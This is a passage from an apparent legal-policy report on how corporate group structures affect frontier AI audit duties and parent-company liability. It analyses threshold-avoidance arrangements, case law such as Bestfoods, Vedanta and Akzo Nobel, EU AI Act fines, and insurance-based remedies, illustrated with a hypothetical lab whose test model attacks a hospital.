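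A group certificate would be difficult too. The multi-site rules require a central function that can order corrections at every site, which is impossible if one owner can block every correction. The joint venture could solve this by giving its own safety team the authority to order corrections in the founding agreement.

Grok 4.5 was closer to a joint project than to a joint venture company. Between April and August, Cursor and xAI worked on a model together without common ownership. If the Illinois Act had applied and the training had exceeded the compute threshold, a regulator could have treated the two companies as a "group of persons acting in concert", and therefore as one developer.

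### Reorganising to avoid an audit

Parent can't get Lab below the revenue thresholds by dividing up its other businesses. If it split Products into ten companies with $20 million of revenue each, all ten would still be Lab's affiliates, and the group's total revenue would stay at $1.11 billion.

Giving up control of Lab could work. If Parent transferred its voting shares in Lab to an independent trust but kept supplying the $400 million a year that Lab spends on AI, the result would depend on how Parent paid.

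| Arrangement | Illinois: yearly revenue | Federal lower tier: revenue over 36 months | Must Lab have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent keeps Lab and splits Products into ten | $1.11 billion | $3.33 billion | Yes, under both |
| Independent Lab; Parent pays $400 million a year for access to models | $410 million | $1.23 billion | Under the federal bill only |
| Independent Lab; Parent lends it $400 million a year | $10 million | $30 million | No |

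The last row works because a loan isn't revenue. The figures apply once the arrangement has settled, because for a while after the split a regulator could argue that the former affiliates' earlier revenue still counts. A regulator could argue that Parent still controls Lab if the loan agreement lets Parent choose Lab's directors or veto its decisions. An ordinary loan without such terms would be much harder to challenge.

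I doubt many companies would do this merely to avoid an audit. A basic audit might cost less than a million dollars, whereas Parent would give up control of its most valuable research. The greater danger is that a group separates its laboratory for another reason, such as attracting investors, and the audit duty ends as a side effect.

Splitting the training between affiliates could also work, because neither text expressly combines their computing. Suppose Lab trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and Lab Two trains it further with another 0.9 × 10²⁶, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold. Both texts count later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a regulator could add the two stages together and treat Lab Two as the developer. Lab Two would reply that the rule is meant for a developer that continues its own work. The regulator has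 the better argument, since the preceding model need not be the developer's own. A legislature could remove the doubt by counting all the computing used to train a model, whoever performed it.

That wouldn't cover a company that trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The new model may inherit dangerous capabilities while using much less computing power. The federal sponsors anticipated this in emergency orders, which would extend to models trained in substantial part on a restricted model's outputs or weights after the order takes effect. They didn't include a similar rule in the definition of a frontier model.

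### Three proposed remedies

One remedy is a successor clause, which transfers duties to whichever company takes over the work. The federal bill has one, but only for emergency orders. A wider clause could make Lab Two adopt Lab's framework, correct Lab's open audit findings and keep Lab's audit date, which would remove the advantage of starting a new 90-day period. The clause should apply to any company that takes over the weights or most of the training team, even if that company buys no shares. But if the researchers resigned one by one and built a new model at an unrelated company, it would be unfair to hold that company to Lab's findings.

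Wider reporting of transfers would help regulators notice changes that the companies didn't regard as important. Companies should have to report when a new company gains the ability to copy the weights, start a training run or release a model, but not every time they make a routine backup. The reports should be confidential, since a public list of places that store weights would help thieves. The federal bill would require a renewed statement by the date of the transfer, but even that could leave a regulator no time to ask questions before the weights moved. Companies must already notify the competition authorities before large mergers in the United States, so their lawyers would be familiar with the idea of a similar notice about safety.

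The third remedy is an audit triggered by the reorganisation itself. Under the federal bill, officials could order extra assessments of very large developers, which would serve this purpose. An IVO would also have to report within seven days if new information led it to determine that its earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer held. Neither rule would cover Lab.

Requiring a full audit after every change would be excessive. Between February and August 2026, xAI got a new parent company, changed its name and gained Cursor as a sister company. Three full audits in just over six months would have overlapped, and an auditor would have had nothing to test after the name change alone.

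A short review of the controls that changed hands would be more useful. After Parent created Lab Two, the auditor could check who now approves training runs, who can copy the new weights, and whether anyone has rehearsed a shutdown at the new data centre. The six to eight weeks that Gomez and colleagues give for a limited review seems a reasonable deadline. Until the auditor finishes, the group should mark those controls as unaudited wherever it publishes the March report.

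## When can a parent be made to answer for a subsidiary under existing law?

Owning a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable for the subsidiary's failures. Courts can disregard the legal separation between the two companies, but they rarely do. A parent may also be liable for what its own staff did, or because it owed a duty of care to the people who were harmed. Both grounds depend on how closely the parent involves itself in the subsidiary's work, so careful supervision can increase its legal exposure. In some areas of European Union law, regulators can also treat the whole group as one business.

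We found no judgment holding the parent of a frontier developer liable for a safety failure. The closest precedents involve chemical plants, mines and oil pipelines, and a hypothetical accident can show how they might apply.

Suppose Lab is testing an upgrade to a model that the group already sells in Europe. Somebody leaves the test machine connected to the internet. The model is supposed to attack a practice network but attacks a real hospital instead, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries when equipment stops. Their claims total $300 million, 30 times Lab's annual revenue.

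### Piercing the corporate veil

A court "pierces the corporate veil" when it makes a shareholder pay what a company owes. The US Supreme Court set out the general rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, text on FindLaw). A parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts unless, among other possibilities, the corporate form would otherwise be misused for a wrongful purpose, most notably fraud. This liability is "derivative", meaning that the parent answers for what the subsidiary did, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the parent took part.

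Owning a subsidiary and sharing managers with it are not enough to make a parent liable for what it does. In *Bestfoods*, the parent owned all of the subsidiary and placed its own officials in senior posts there. The appeal court still refused to pierce the corporate veil, because the companies had kept separate identities and the parent hadn't used the subsidiary for fraud or to subvert justice. According to *US v Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003), the Supreme Court did not examine derivative liability in detail because no party challenged that ruling. The Court also left open whether state or federal law decides when to pierce the veil under a federal pollution statute. The same uncertainty could arise under a federal AI statute.

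English law has a stricter test for piercing the corporate veil. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court largely confined it to cases where someone uses a company they control to evade an existing legal obligation.

The injured patients would probably point to Lab's dependence on Parent's money. If Parent paid Lab's bills month by month and kept Lab's bank account almost empty, the patients could argue that Parent had set Lab up so that nobody could collect from it. But Lab has its own staff and does real work, and corporate groups have many legitimate reasons for putting research in a separate company. The patients would have a much stronger case if Parent moved Lab's remaining assets to Products the week after the attack.

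### What the parent itself did

*Bestfoods* matters more for what the Supreme Court decided about a parent's own conduct. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, created a subsidiary in 1965 to buy a chemical business near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant had already polluted the soil and groundwater, and it continued to do so under the new owner. The subsidiary no longer existed when the US government sued in 1989 to recover clean-up costs under CERCLA, a federal statute that makes anyone who operates a polluting facility pay to clean it up.

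The trial judge held CPC liable mainly because it owned the subsidiary and its officials helped to run it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It held that the judge should have asked whether CPC operated the plant, not whether it controlled the subsidiary. To be an operator under CERCLA, a company must manage, direct or conduct operations that specifically concern pollution, or make decisions about complying with environmental rules.

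A parent could do this in several ways:

- It could run the plant in place of the subsidiary, or jointly with it.
- Someone who holds posts at both companies could run the plant on the parent's behalf.
- Someone who works only for the parent could direct activities at the plant.

Courts presume that people who hold posts at both the parent and the subsidiary are acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. The presumption weakens if they do something that plainly harms the subsidiary and benefits the parent.

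CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, had no post at the subsidiary. The trial judge had found that he was heavily involved in its environmental problems and that he issued directives about how it should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might make CPC an operator, but sent the case back to the lower court for more detail about what Williams had done.

A parent does not become an operator through ordinary oversight, such as monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies. The test is whether the actions of the parent's agent at the facility are "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". This test is hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody has established what normal oversight of a laboratory looks like. If most parents began to approve each large training run, a court might come to see this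 as ordinary oversight.

Suppose a safety director who works only for Parent told Lab to shorten its isolation checks to meet a release date. She would be in much the same position as Williams. CERCLA wouldn't apply, because the hospital attack didn't involve hazardous waste. But the Supreme Court relied partly on an older principle, that a corporation is responsible for wrongs its agents commit in the course of its business. The patients could therefore sue Parent for the director's carelessness without piercing the veil.

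They would have a weaker case if she had only approved Lab's budget and read its quarterly reports. If she also sat on Lab's board and gave the instruction at a board meeting, the court would start by presuming that she was acting for Lab.

*Bestfoods* could also influence how judges read AI statutes. The Illinois Act penalises those who operate a large frontier model without a disclosure statement, but doesn't define "operate". A judge deciding whether Parent operated Lab's model might well start by asking what Parent's staff did with the model itself.

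### A duty of care to the people harmed

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm as a result. Two UK Supreme Court judgments explain when a parent may owe this duty to people outside the group.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambians living near the Nchanga copper mine sued the mine's Zambian operator and the operator's British parent, Vedanta, claiming that toxic discharges had damaged their health and farmland. Vedanta argued that holding it responsible would be a novel extension of negligence law. The Court disagreed, because the ordinary rules already cover when one person owes a duty of care regarding another's harmful activities. The parent-subsidiary relationship neither creates nor excludes that duty.

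A group-wide safety policy can create a duty if the parent takes active steps, such as training, supervision and enforcement, to make subsidiaries follow it. A parent can also incur a duty by publicly claiming to supervise its subsidiaries in this way, even if the claim is untrue. The Court said that a parent that then does nothing may have abdicated "a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". According to RPC's *Duty of care can exist between parent company and third parties*, the Court considered that Vedanta's published material could fairly be read as asserting that it had assumed responsibility for environmental standards.

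*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills in the Niger Delta. More than 40,000 Nigerians sued a Nigerian subsidiary and its British parent, Royal Dutch Shell. Drawing on *Vedanta*, their lawyers listed four situations in which a parent might owe a duty, set out in Quadrant Chambers' *The Supreme Court revisits corporate responsibility for environmental damage*:

- The parent takes over the management of the dangerous activity, or shares it.
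- It supplies defective safety advice or policies, which the subsidiary follows as a matter of course.
- It issues group-wide safety policies and takes active steps to see that subsidiaries carry them out.
- It holds itself out as supervising and controlling the subsidiary to a particular degree.

Lord Hamblen, who gave the judgment, accepted these as convenient headings but not as special tests.

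The lower courts had treated the parent's control of the subsidiary as critical. The Supreme Court considered it only a starting point, because every parent controls its subsidiary in some sense. A court must determine how far the parent took over or shared the management of the relevant activity, in this case running the pipelines. A subsidiary can keep formal control of its work while letting the parent's people manage part of it. Wilde (2021), in *Extraterritorial liability of parent company for the torts of its subsidiary*, describes the claimants' task as finding a "management pathway" from London to the Niger Delta.

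Internal documents can reveal that pathway. Shell's documents showed that it was organised by type of business and by function, across its separate companies. If a single safety team instructed Lab, Cloud and Products, the patients' lawyers might learn more about who managed the test from the team's emails than from the group's ownership chart.

Both judgments decided only whether English courts should hear the claims. At that stage a judge normally accepts the claimants' facts unless they are demonstrably untrue or unsupportable, so neither case shows that a parent was at fault. *Chandler v Cape* (2012), which *Vedanta* confirmed, is firmer authority because it held a parent liable to a subsidiary's former employee who had developed an asbestos disease. Wilde notes that a Dutch appeal court had also found that Royal Dutch Shell could be liable for Nigerian spills because of how much control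 it exercised.

In the hospital case, suppose that Parent's annual report stated that a central team supervised every dangerous test, but the team had never visited Lab. This would resemble the fourth situation in *Okpabi*. The patients would still have to prove that a careful supervisor would have noticed the internet connection and that somebody would have disconnected it in time. If the team had instead written Lab's isolation rules and forgotten to mention internet access, they could rely on the defective policy. They would also need a court with power over Parent, and the law might differ if that court was outside the UK. (Many American states recognise a similar duty when one company takes on another's safety work and does it carelessly.)

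### The group as a single undertaking

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", which are businesses rather than individual companies, so a parent and its subsidiaries can together form one undertaking. In *Akzo Nobel*, the European Court of Justice (2009) upheld a fine on a parent for its subsidiaries' part in a cartel. When a parent owns 100% of a subsidiary, the authorities may presume, without other evidence, that the parent exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct.

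The parent is then jointly and severally liable, so the European Commission can collect the whole fine from it. This holds even if the parent took no part in the cartel, according to European Sources Online. Mondaq (2009) reports that Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, argued that a parent "pulls the strings" and so can't shift responsibility to its subsidiaries.

The parent can rebut the presumption of decisive influence with evidence about its organisational, economic and legal links to the subsidiary. In a 2012 case about Shell, described by the New Law Journal, the EU's General Court accepted that this could be difficult. Parent owns all of Lab, so under competition law it would have to prove that Lab acted independently. The presumption wouldn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation based on its 26% stake in October 2025, so the Commission would have to prove decisive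 influence, though the Foundation's power to appoint every director would be strong evidence of it.

Data-protection law has adopted part of this idea. ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group, faced prosecution for keeping former customers' data for too long. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* reports that the prosecutor sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's own. In February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that the undertaking's turnover determines the maximum fine. According to Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability*, the group's turnover counts even if the parent had no responsibility for the breach.

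McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* explains that when judges set a fine within the maximum, they must also consider the real economic capacity of the company that has to pay. The group's wealth may justify a larger fine even if the breach is not serious enough for the maximum.

In *Akzo Nobel* the parent itself had to pay, whereas under *ILVA* the parent's wealth raised the limit on its subsidiary's fine without making the parent a defendant.

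### How far the AI Act follows

The EU AI Act uses the word "undertaking" in its main provision on fines in Article 99 but not in the one in Article 101. Article 99 covers breaches such as using a prohibited AI practice, for which the maximum fine is €35 million or, if the offender is an undertaking, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, and sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of "their" worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Grammatically, "their" refers to the providers.

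The Commission would have a good argument that *ILVA*'s reading of "undertaking" applies to Article 99, because legislators used the same word for the same purpose. The argument isn't certain to succeed, because the Court in *ILVA* relied on a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the data-protection law) that links "undertaking" to competition law, and the AI Act has no equivalent recital. The case for counting a group's turnover under Article 101 is weaker still, since that article doesn't use "undertaking" in setting the limit on fines.

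Suppose that Lab was the model's provider because it supplied the model in Europe under its own name, and that the failed test also broke the Act's rules on systemic risk.

| Whose turnover counts | 3% of turnover | Maximum under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's | $0.3 million | €15 million |
| Products', if Products is the provider | $6 million | €15 million |
| The whole group's | $33.3 million | The equivalent of $33.3 million |

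On the literal reading, the maximum would be the same whether Lab or Products was the provider, because both are too small for the percentage to matter. For a group with $300 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $9 billion if group turnover counted, but could be as low as €15 million if a small subsidiary was the provider and only its own turnover counted.

Neither article expressly makes a parent pay a subsidiary's fine. The Commission could argue that the *Akzo Nobel* presumption also applies under the AI Act, but that presumption comes from competition law, which places its duties on undertakings, while the AI Act places the relevant duties on providers. A court would need a further reason to make Parent pay, such as evidence that Parent was itself a provider.

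### California's attempt to stop avoidance

California's SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a clause on companies structured to avoid liability. A version of the clause was in the bill when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it remained in the text that the legislature passed in August. Courts would have had to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, as far as the law allowed, on two conditions:

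- The affiliates had purposely and unreasonably designed their corporate structure to limit or avoid liability.
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction, under the bill's enforcement section.

The clause would have made veil-piercing more predictable by giving judges a definite test and requiring them to act when the facts met it. But the Attorney General would have had to prove purpose, and avoiding liability may be only one of a group's reasons for creating a separate laboratory. In the hypothetical group, an old email that recommended creating Lab "to keep AI claims away from Cloud" would help to prove purpose, but showing that Lab was poor and Cloud was rich would not be enough.

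California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has no such clause, and neither does the July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act. We found none in the Illinois Act or in New York's RAISE Act as amended.

This could make federal penalties hard to collect. Under the US House bill, a frontier developer could owe up to $1 million per violation of the transparency and audit rules, and each day would count as a separate violation. If Lab broke one rule for 30 days, it could owe $30 million, three times its annual revenue. The bill doesn't give the government a special way to collect these penalties from Parent. It would let states keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims and veil-piercing would remain available against most defendants.

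### Immunity for the verification organisation

The federal bill does make an exception for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from federal and state claims for losses that result if a catastrophic risk from that model materialises. The immunity would exclude only death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

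A claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a civil case usually requires. Carelessness wouldn't be enough, and an IVO that had followed its legal duties and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The claimant also couldn't demand internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request.

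Lab isn't large enough to need an IVO, but suppose it were, and a careless assessor missed the open internet connection. The 60 injured patients could not recover from the IVO, because carelessness isn't wilful misconduct. The hospital couldn't recover the cost of its damaged equipment even if the misconduct were wilful, because the exception covers only death and injury.

The IVO might be easier to sue over a smaller accident. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If only five patients were injured, their lawyers could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised, so the immunity didn't apply.

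The immunity is probably meant to persuade firms to do the work, since one missed fault could otherwise bankrupt them. The government would still have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But revoking a licence doesn't compensate anyone for their injuries, so if Lab has little money and the IVO is immune, the patients have even more reason to pursue Parent.

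The immunity doesn't cover the auditors who would check whether developers comply with their own frameworks. It doesn't cover developers or their parents either.

### The incentive to stay distant

A parent that wants to avoid lawsuits could conclude from these cases that it should leave safety to its subsidiary. The Supreme Court thought CPC might be liable partly because it had an environmental specialist who intervened at the plant. In a footnote, the Court also quoted with approval a hypothetical about a parent that observes every corporate formality and gives its subsidiary enough money, but supervises hazardous waste every day. Such a parent should be liable as an operator even though no court would pierce the veil. In *Vedanta*, training, supervision and enforcement could turn a group policy into a duty of care.

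The same activities make a group audit or certificate worth having. If Parent runs the central function for a group certificate well, its records will show that it knew about Lab's faults and could have corrected them, and the patients' lawyers would want those records.

Close supervision could reduce accidents but cost Parent more. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose it cuts the yearly chance of the hospital accident from 4% to 2% but raises the chance that a court makes Parent pay from 10% to 60%.

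| | Parent stays distant | Parent supervises closely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to patients each year | 4% × $300 million = $12 million | 2% × $300 million = $6 million |
| Expected liability for Parent each year | 10% × $12 million = $1.2 million | 60% × $6 million = $3.6 million |

Supervision would prevent $6 million of expected harm a year, but it would add $2.4 million to Parent's expected liability, on top of the supervisors' pay. A parent that considered only lawsuits would therefore choose not to supervise.

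But an accident could also cost Parent money outside of lawsuits. If those losses exceeded $120 million, halving the chance of an accident would save Parent more than the extra $2.4 million. Parent might lose that much if regulators stopped Lab's work for four months while Parent kept paying bills of $400 million a year. A group that depends on its laboratory therefore has a strong reason to supervise it, whatever the courts decide.

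Supervision may also create less liability than the calculation suggests. The Supreme Court in *Bestfoods* protected ordinary monitoring, budget control and general policies. Parent would still have a good argument that it was acting as an investor if it required a yearly audit of Lab, read the results and refused to fund a project until Lab had corrected the faults. It would be at greater risk if its staff chose the settings for each test.

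A duty of care is also only the first part of a negligence claim. A parent that supervised competently could use its records to show that it took reasonable care, and the patients would then lose even if it owed them a duty. Wilde points out that the *Okpabi* claimants still had to prove that policies were defective or that somebody had acted negligently. This defence would be less useful under a statute such as CERCLA, which can make an operator pay without proof of carelessness.

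Staying distant has its own dangers. The table compares three ways that Parent might behave before the hospital accident.

| Possible liability | Supervises closely | Claims to supervise but doesn't | Stays distant and makes no claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piercing the veil | Unlikely if Lab keeps its own accounts and has enough money | Unlikely on the same conditions | Unlikely, unless Parent misuses Lab to escape its debts |
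| Parent's own conduct | Possible if Parent's staff directed the test | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Duty of care | Likely to exist, but Parent may show that it took care | May exist because of the public claim, and Parent has little evidence of care | Unlikely |
| Group turnover in an EU fine | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A parent would have the weakest defense to a duty-of-care claim if it advertised supervision that it didn't carry out. It could avoid this by saying nothing, but customers and investors expect large technology groups to describe how they manage AI risk, so a silent parent might lose business to one that promised supervision and provided it.

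European law favors distant parents less. Under *ILVA*, the group's turnover raises the maximum fine however little the parent was involved. Under *Akzo Nobel*, distance protects the parent of a wholly owned subsidiary only if it can prove that the subsidiary acted independently, and few parents can. If the Court of Justice extended these rules to the AI Act, Parent would gain little in Europe by ignoring Lab.

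None of this shows how parents behave in practice. The day after the *Vedanta* judgment, Robert McCorquodale, a barrister who represented two campaigning organisations in the case, warned in Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) that some companies might avoid setting group-wide human rights and environmental standards to escape a duty of care. Freshfields' *Lungowe v Vedanta* also suggested that the ruling could affect how companies write sustainability policies, since those policies were key to the Court's reasoning. Researchers could test whether AI companies respond in this way by comparing groups' internal safety rules before and after a court first holds the parent of a developer liable.

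## Which unit should carry responsibility for a safety failure?

The company that runs a dangerous activity should have to run it safely, and its parent should have to oversee that work and pay for any damage the company can't afford. Few units could do all of this well. In the hypothetical group, for example, Lab understands the models but has little money. Parent can raise money from Cloud and Products, but it has no staff who would notice a test going wrong.

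People who disagree about responsibility may have different duties in mind. An operating duty is to do the work safely, and an oversight duty is to check how someone else does it and step in when necessary. A reporting duty is to tell the authorities what happened, and a duty of financial backing is to have money available to compensate victims. American frontier AI laws deal mostly with operating and reporting duties and hardly at all with compensation.

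### Five candidates

Lawmakers in Illinois and the sponsors of the federal bill gave the routine duties to the company that trains the model, while the European Union gave them to the company that puts it on the market. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has also focused on release. His lawsuit of June 2026 accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing unsafe products, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). He has since asked for an order barring the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party.

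*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, argues that shareholders, including parent companies, should pay for injuries that a company can't afford to compensate. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made affiliates jointly liable, but only if they had structured the group to avoid liability. British financial regulators hold both companies and named managers accountable. The paper covers companies in general and the British rules cover finance, so applying either to an AI group is an extrapolation.

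The table judges the five candidates by the same tests.

| Who answers | Can it prevent the harm? | Will it know of the danger? | Can it pay? | Can outsiders identify it in advance? | What does the rule encourage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, which trains the model | Often, but it relies on Cloud for security and Parent for money | Yes for tests, less so for theft | No | Yes, if training records are reliable | Careful training, but also putting laboratories in poor companies |
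| Parent | Yes, through budgets and orders, but slowly | Only if somebody reports it | Usually | Yes, unless control is disputed | Funding safety work, or giving up control of Lab |
| Lab and Parent jointly | Yes | Between them, usually | Usually | Yes | Checking each other, or each waiting for the other |
| Products, which deploys it | Only after Lab hands over the model | Misuse by customers, but not failed tests | Partly | Yes, from the brand | Careful release and monitoring |
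| Named officers | Within their authority | If staff tell them | Almost never | Only if the group names them beforehand | Attention and good records, or hiding mistakes |

The Products unit is the weakest choice for a frontier developer, because a rule that applied only from release would have missed the test and training incidents of 2026. The deployer should still be responsible for what it controls, such as the decision to remove a filter after Lab has approved the model.

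It makes sense to assign operating duties to Lab, because its staff can stop a bad experiment sooner than a board can meet. But requiring a developer to follow its own safety framework can lead it to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that this has happened. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. The coalition considers it weaker than OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies largely to models released outside the company. Moving the duty from Lab to Parent wouldn't solve this, since Parent could write a narrow framework too.

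### When the responsible company can't pay

Suppose Lab has $100 million in assets and causes $1 billion in damage. Even if Lab hands over everything it has, the victims bear the other $900 million unless Parent, an insurer or the state pays. The shortfall would probably be larger, because Lab's lenders may have first claim on some of its assets, its researchers can leave, and few buyers would want a model that had just attacked a hospital.

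The next table shows how other sources of money would change the result. It assumes that an insurance policy would pay up to $400 million and that the victims could collect up to $600 million from Parent.

| Sources of money | Lab pays | Insurer pays | Parent pays | Unpaid damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | $100 million | | | $900 million |
| Lab and an insurer | $100 million | $400 million | | $500 million |
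| Lab and Parent | $100 million | | $600 million | $300 million |
| Lab, an insurer and Parent | $100 million | $400 million | $500 million | None |

A lab's lack of money also affects how careful it is before an accident. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), whose title refers to those who can't pay what a court orders. Such a company has too little reason to take care because it ignores the part of the loss it will never pay. It may also take on dangerous work that wouldn't be worthwhile if it had to pay for all the harm.

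Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and better isolation of tests would halve this chance at a cost of $2 million a year. The isolation would prevent 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But Lab can lose only $100 million, so it would expect to save only 0.5% × $100 million = $500,000 a year. A manager who looked only at Lab's accounts would reject the isolation.

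### The case for making the parent pay

If Parent had to cover the unpaid damage and could afford to, it would count the full $5 million saving and pay for the isolation. That is the main economic argument for parent liability. Parent receives Lab's profits, so it should also bear the losses if Lab harms strangers. Hansmann and Kraakman stress that strangers, unlike lenders, can't protect themselves by contract.

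The best evidence for this argument comes from pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions by affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% after *Bestfoods* gave some American parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The subsidiaries apparently polluted more because they invested less in reducing pollution, not because they produced more. AI safety differs from pollution in that a parent might underfund it for years without any visible result, whereas factories pollute every day in amounts that researchers can measure.

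Parent companies should be automatically liable, at least for damage that a subsidiary can't pay for. In the earlier hospital example, close supervision raised Parent's expected liability from $1.2 million to $3.6 million a year because it made Parent easier to sue. If Parent always had to pay, the same supervision would lower its expected liability from $12 million to $6 million a year, so Parent would no longer gain by avoiding supervision.

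A legislature could, in one sentence, require whoever controls a frontier developer to pay any damages the developer owes and can't cover, but it would still have to define control.

### The case against

The usual defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest in a company without watching everything it does. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel make this argument in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), but recognise that it is weaker when the shareholder is another company. If victims can claim the parent company's assets, the individuals who own shares in the parent still lose no more than they invested.

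Parent liability could also discourage useful research. With a 1% yearly chance of $1 billion in damage, Parent's expected cost would be at most $10 million a year, or 2.5% of the $400 million that Lab spends on AI. That wouldn't stop many projects. A 10% chance might stop more, and economists would normally approve, because a project that can't cover the harm it causes may not be worth doing. The objection is stronger if Lab's work benefits many people who never pay for it. Parent would then pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, and might cancel research that is worth doing for society as a whole.

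Another objection is that making Parent pay would blur who is responsible for operations. Lab's managers might take less care if they knew Parent would pay. Parent's lawyers, worried about the bill, might start approving experiments they don't understand, and Lab's staff might then assume that somebody at Parent had checked the network connection. BP's refineries had similar confusion about who was responsible for what. The remedy is to keep the duty to pay separate from the duty to operate. Parent can pay for a failed test while Lab remains responsible for unplugging the machine, and Parent can recover some of the money by cutting the bonuses of managers who broke the rules.

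The hardest objection to answer is that Parent could escape liability, as it could the audit duty, by giving up control of Lab and lending it money instead. Victims could then sue only Lab, a poor company. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), linked growth in the number of small firms in hazardous American industries to the wish to escape liability. Compulsory insurance would reduce Parent's incentive to do this, because an independent Lab would need cover too.

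### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category to which American courts already apply strict liability. Victims would no longer have to prove what a careful laboratory would have done, which is difficult when so few standards exist.

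Some AI disasters could be too large for anyone to insure or compensate. Weil proposes adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a failed test causes $10 million in damage and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion. A court could add 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million to the damages. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk of the larger disaster. The one-in-a-thousand figure would be hard to prove, since two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred.

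Strict liability works badly on its own against a poor company, as Shavell showed. Suppose the better isolation costs $800,000 a year instead of $2 million, and that courts would find Lab negligent without it. Under a negligence rule, Lab would buy the isolation, because doing so would free it from liability and save it an expected $1 million (1% × $100 million). Under strict liability, Lab would still have to pay for any accident that happened despite the isolation, so it would save only $500,000 and would refuse to buy it. A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore needs a parent or an insurer to cover damages the developer can't pay.

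Cristian Trout proposes such a scheme in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on nuclear power. Developers would have strict liability for the most serious AI incidents, up to a limit, and would have to insure against it. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. This makes the responsible company easy to identify and saves victims from having to sue a dozen suppliers. Trout also expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for better safety rules. (By January 2026 he worked for the AI Underwriting Company, which gives him an interest in the market for such insurance.)

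Exclusive liability would suit the hypothetical group less well. If only Lab could be liable, victims couldn't sue Cloud for careless storage of the weights, and they couldn't collect from Parent once the insurance ran out. Parent could fix the second problem by guaranteeing Lab's debts to victims, and a regulator could require that guarantee before Lab trained a frontier model.

The nuclear industry also has a way to provide more money than one insurer would risk. American reactor owners buy private insurance for each site, and after an accident that exceeds this coverage, they must all contribute to a common fund, which can exceed $15 billion. Frontier developers could do the same. A developer that might have to pay for a rival's accident would have a strong reason to support tougher audits of that rival. But insurers have more than 60 years of experience with reactors and very little with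 frontier models, so their early prices would be guesses. The state could protect victims by covering the remaining damage, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that Parent had escaped.

### Named officers

Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have needed written statements of what each is responsible for. Regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his or her area. These rules are meant to stop every manager from claiming that a decision belonged to somebody else. The fines aren't expected to compensate victims, since an officer with $5 million in savings could cover only 0.5% of a $1 billion loss.

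AI rules have begun to address who is responsible within a company, but mostly without personal penalties. The European Code of Practice asks developers of the riskiest models to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for providing independent assurance. The Illinois audit also covers the authority of senior staff. The federal bill reserves prison for people who wilfully defy emergency orders.

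In a group, the main danger is holding the wrong person responsible. Parent could appoint a safety officer at Lab, refuse her the money for better isolation, and let her take the blame when a test escaped. An officer should answer only for decisions she had the power and the budget to change. If Parent's board overruled her, the directors who voted for that should answer instead, and the minutes should record their names. Harsh penalties could also lead officers to conceal near misses, so a law should treat someone who promptly reports a mistake much more leniently than someone who hides it.

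### OpenAI's safety committee

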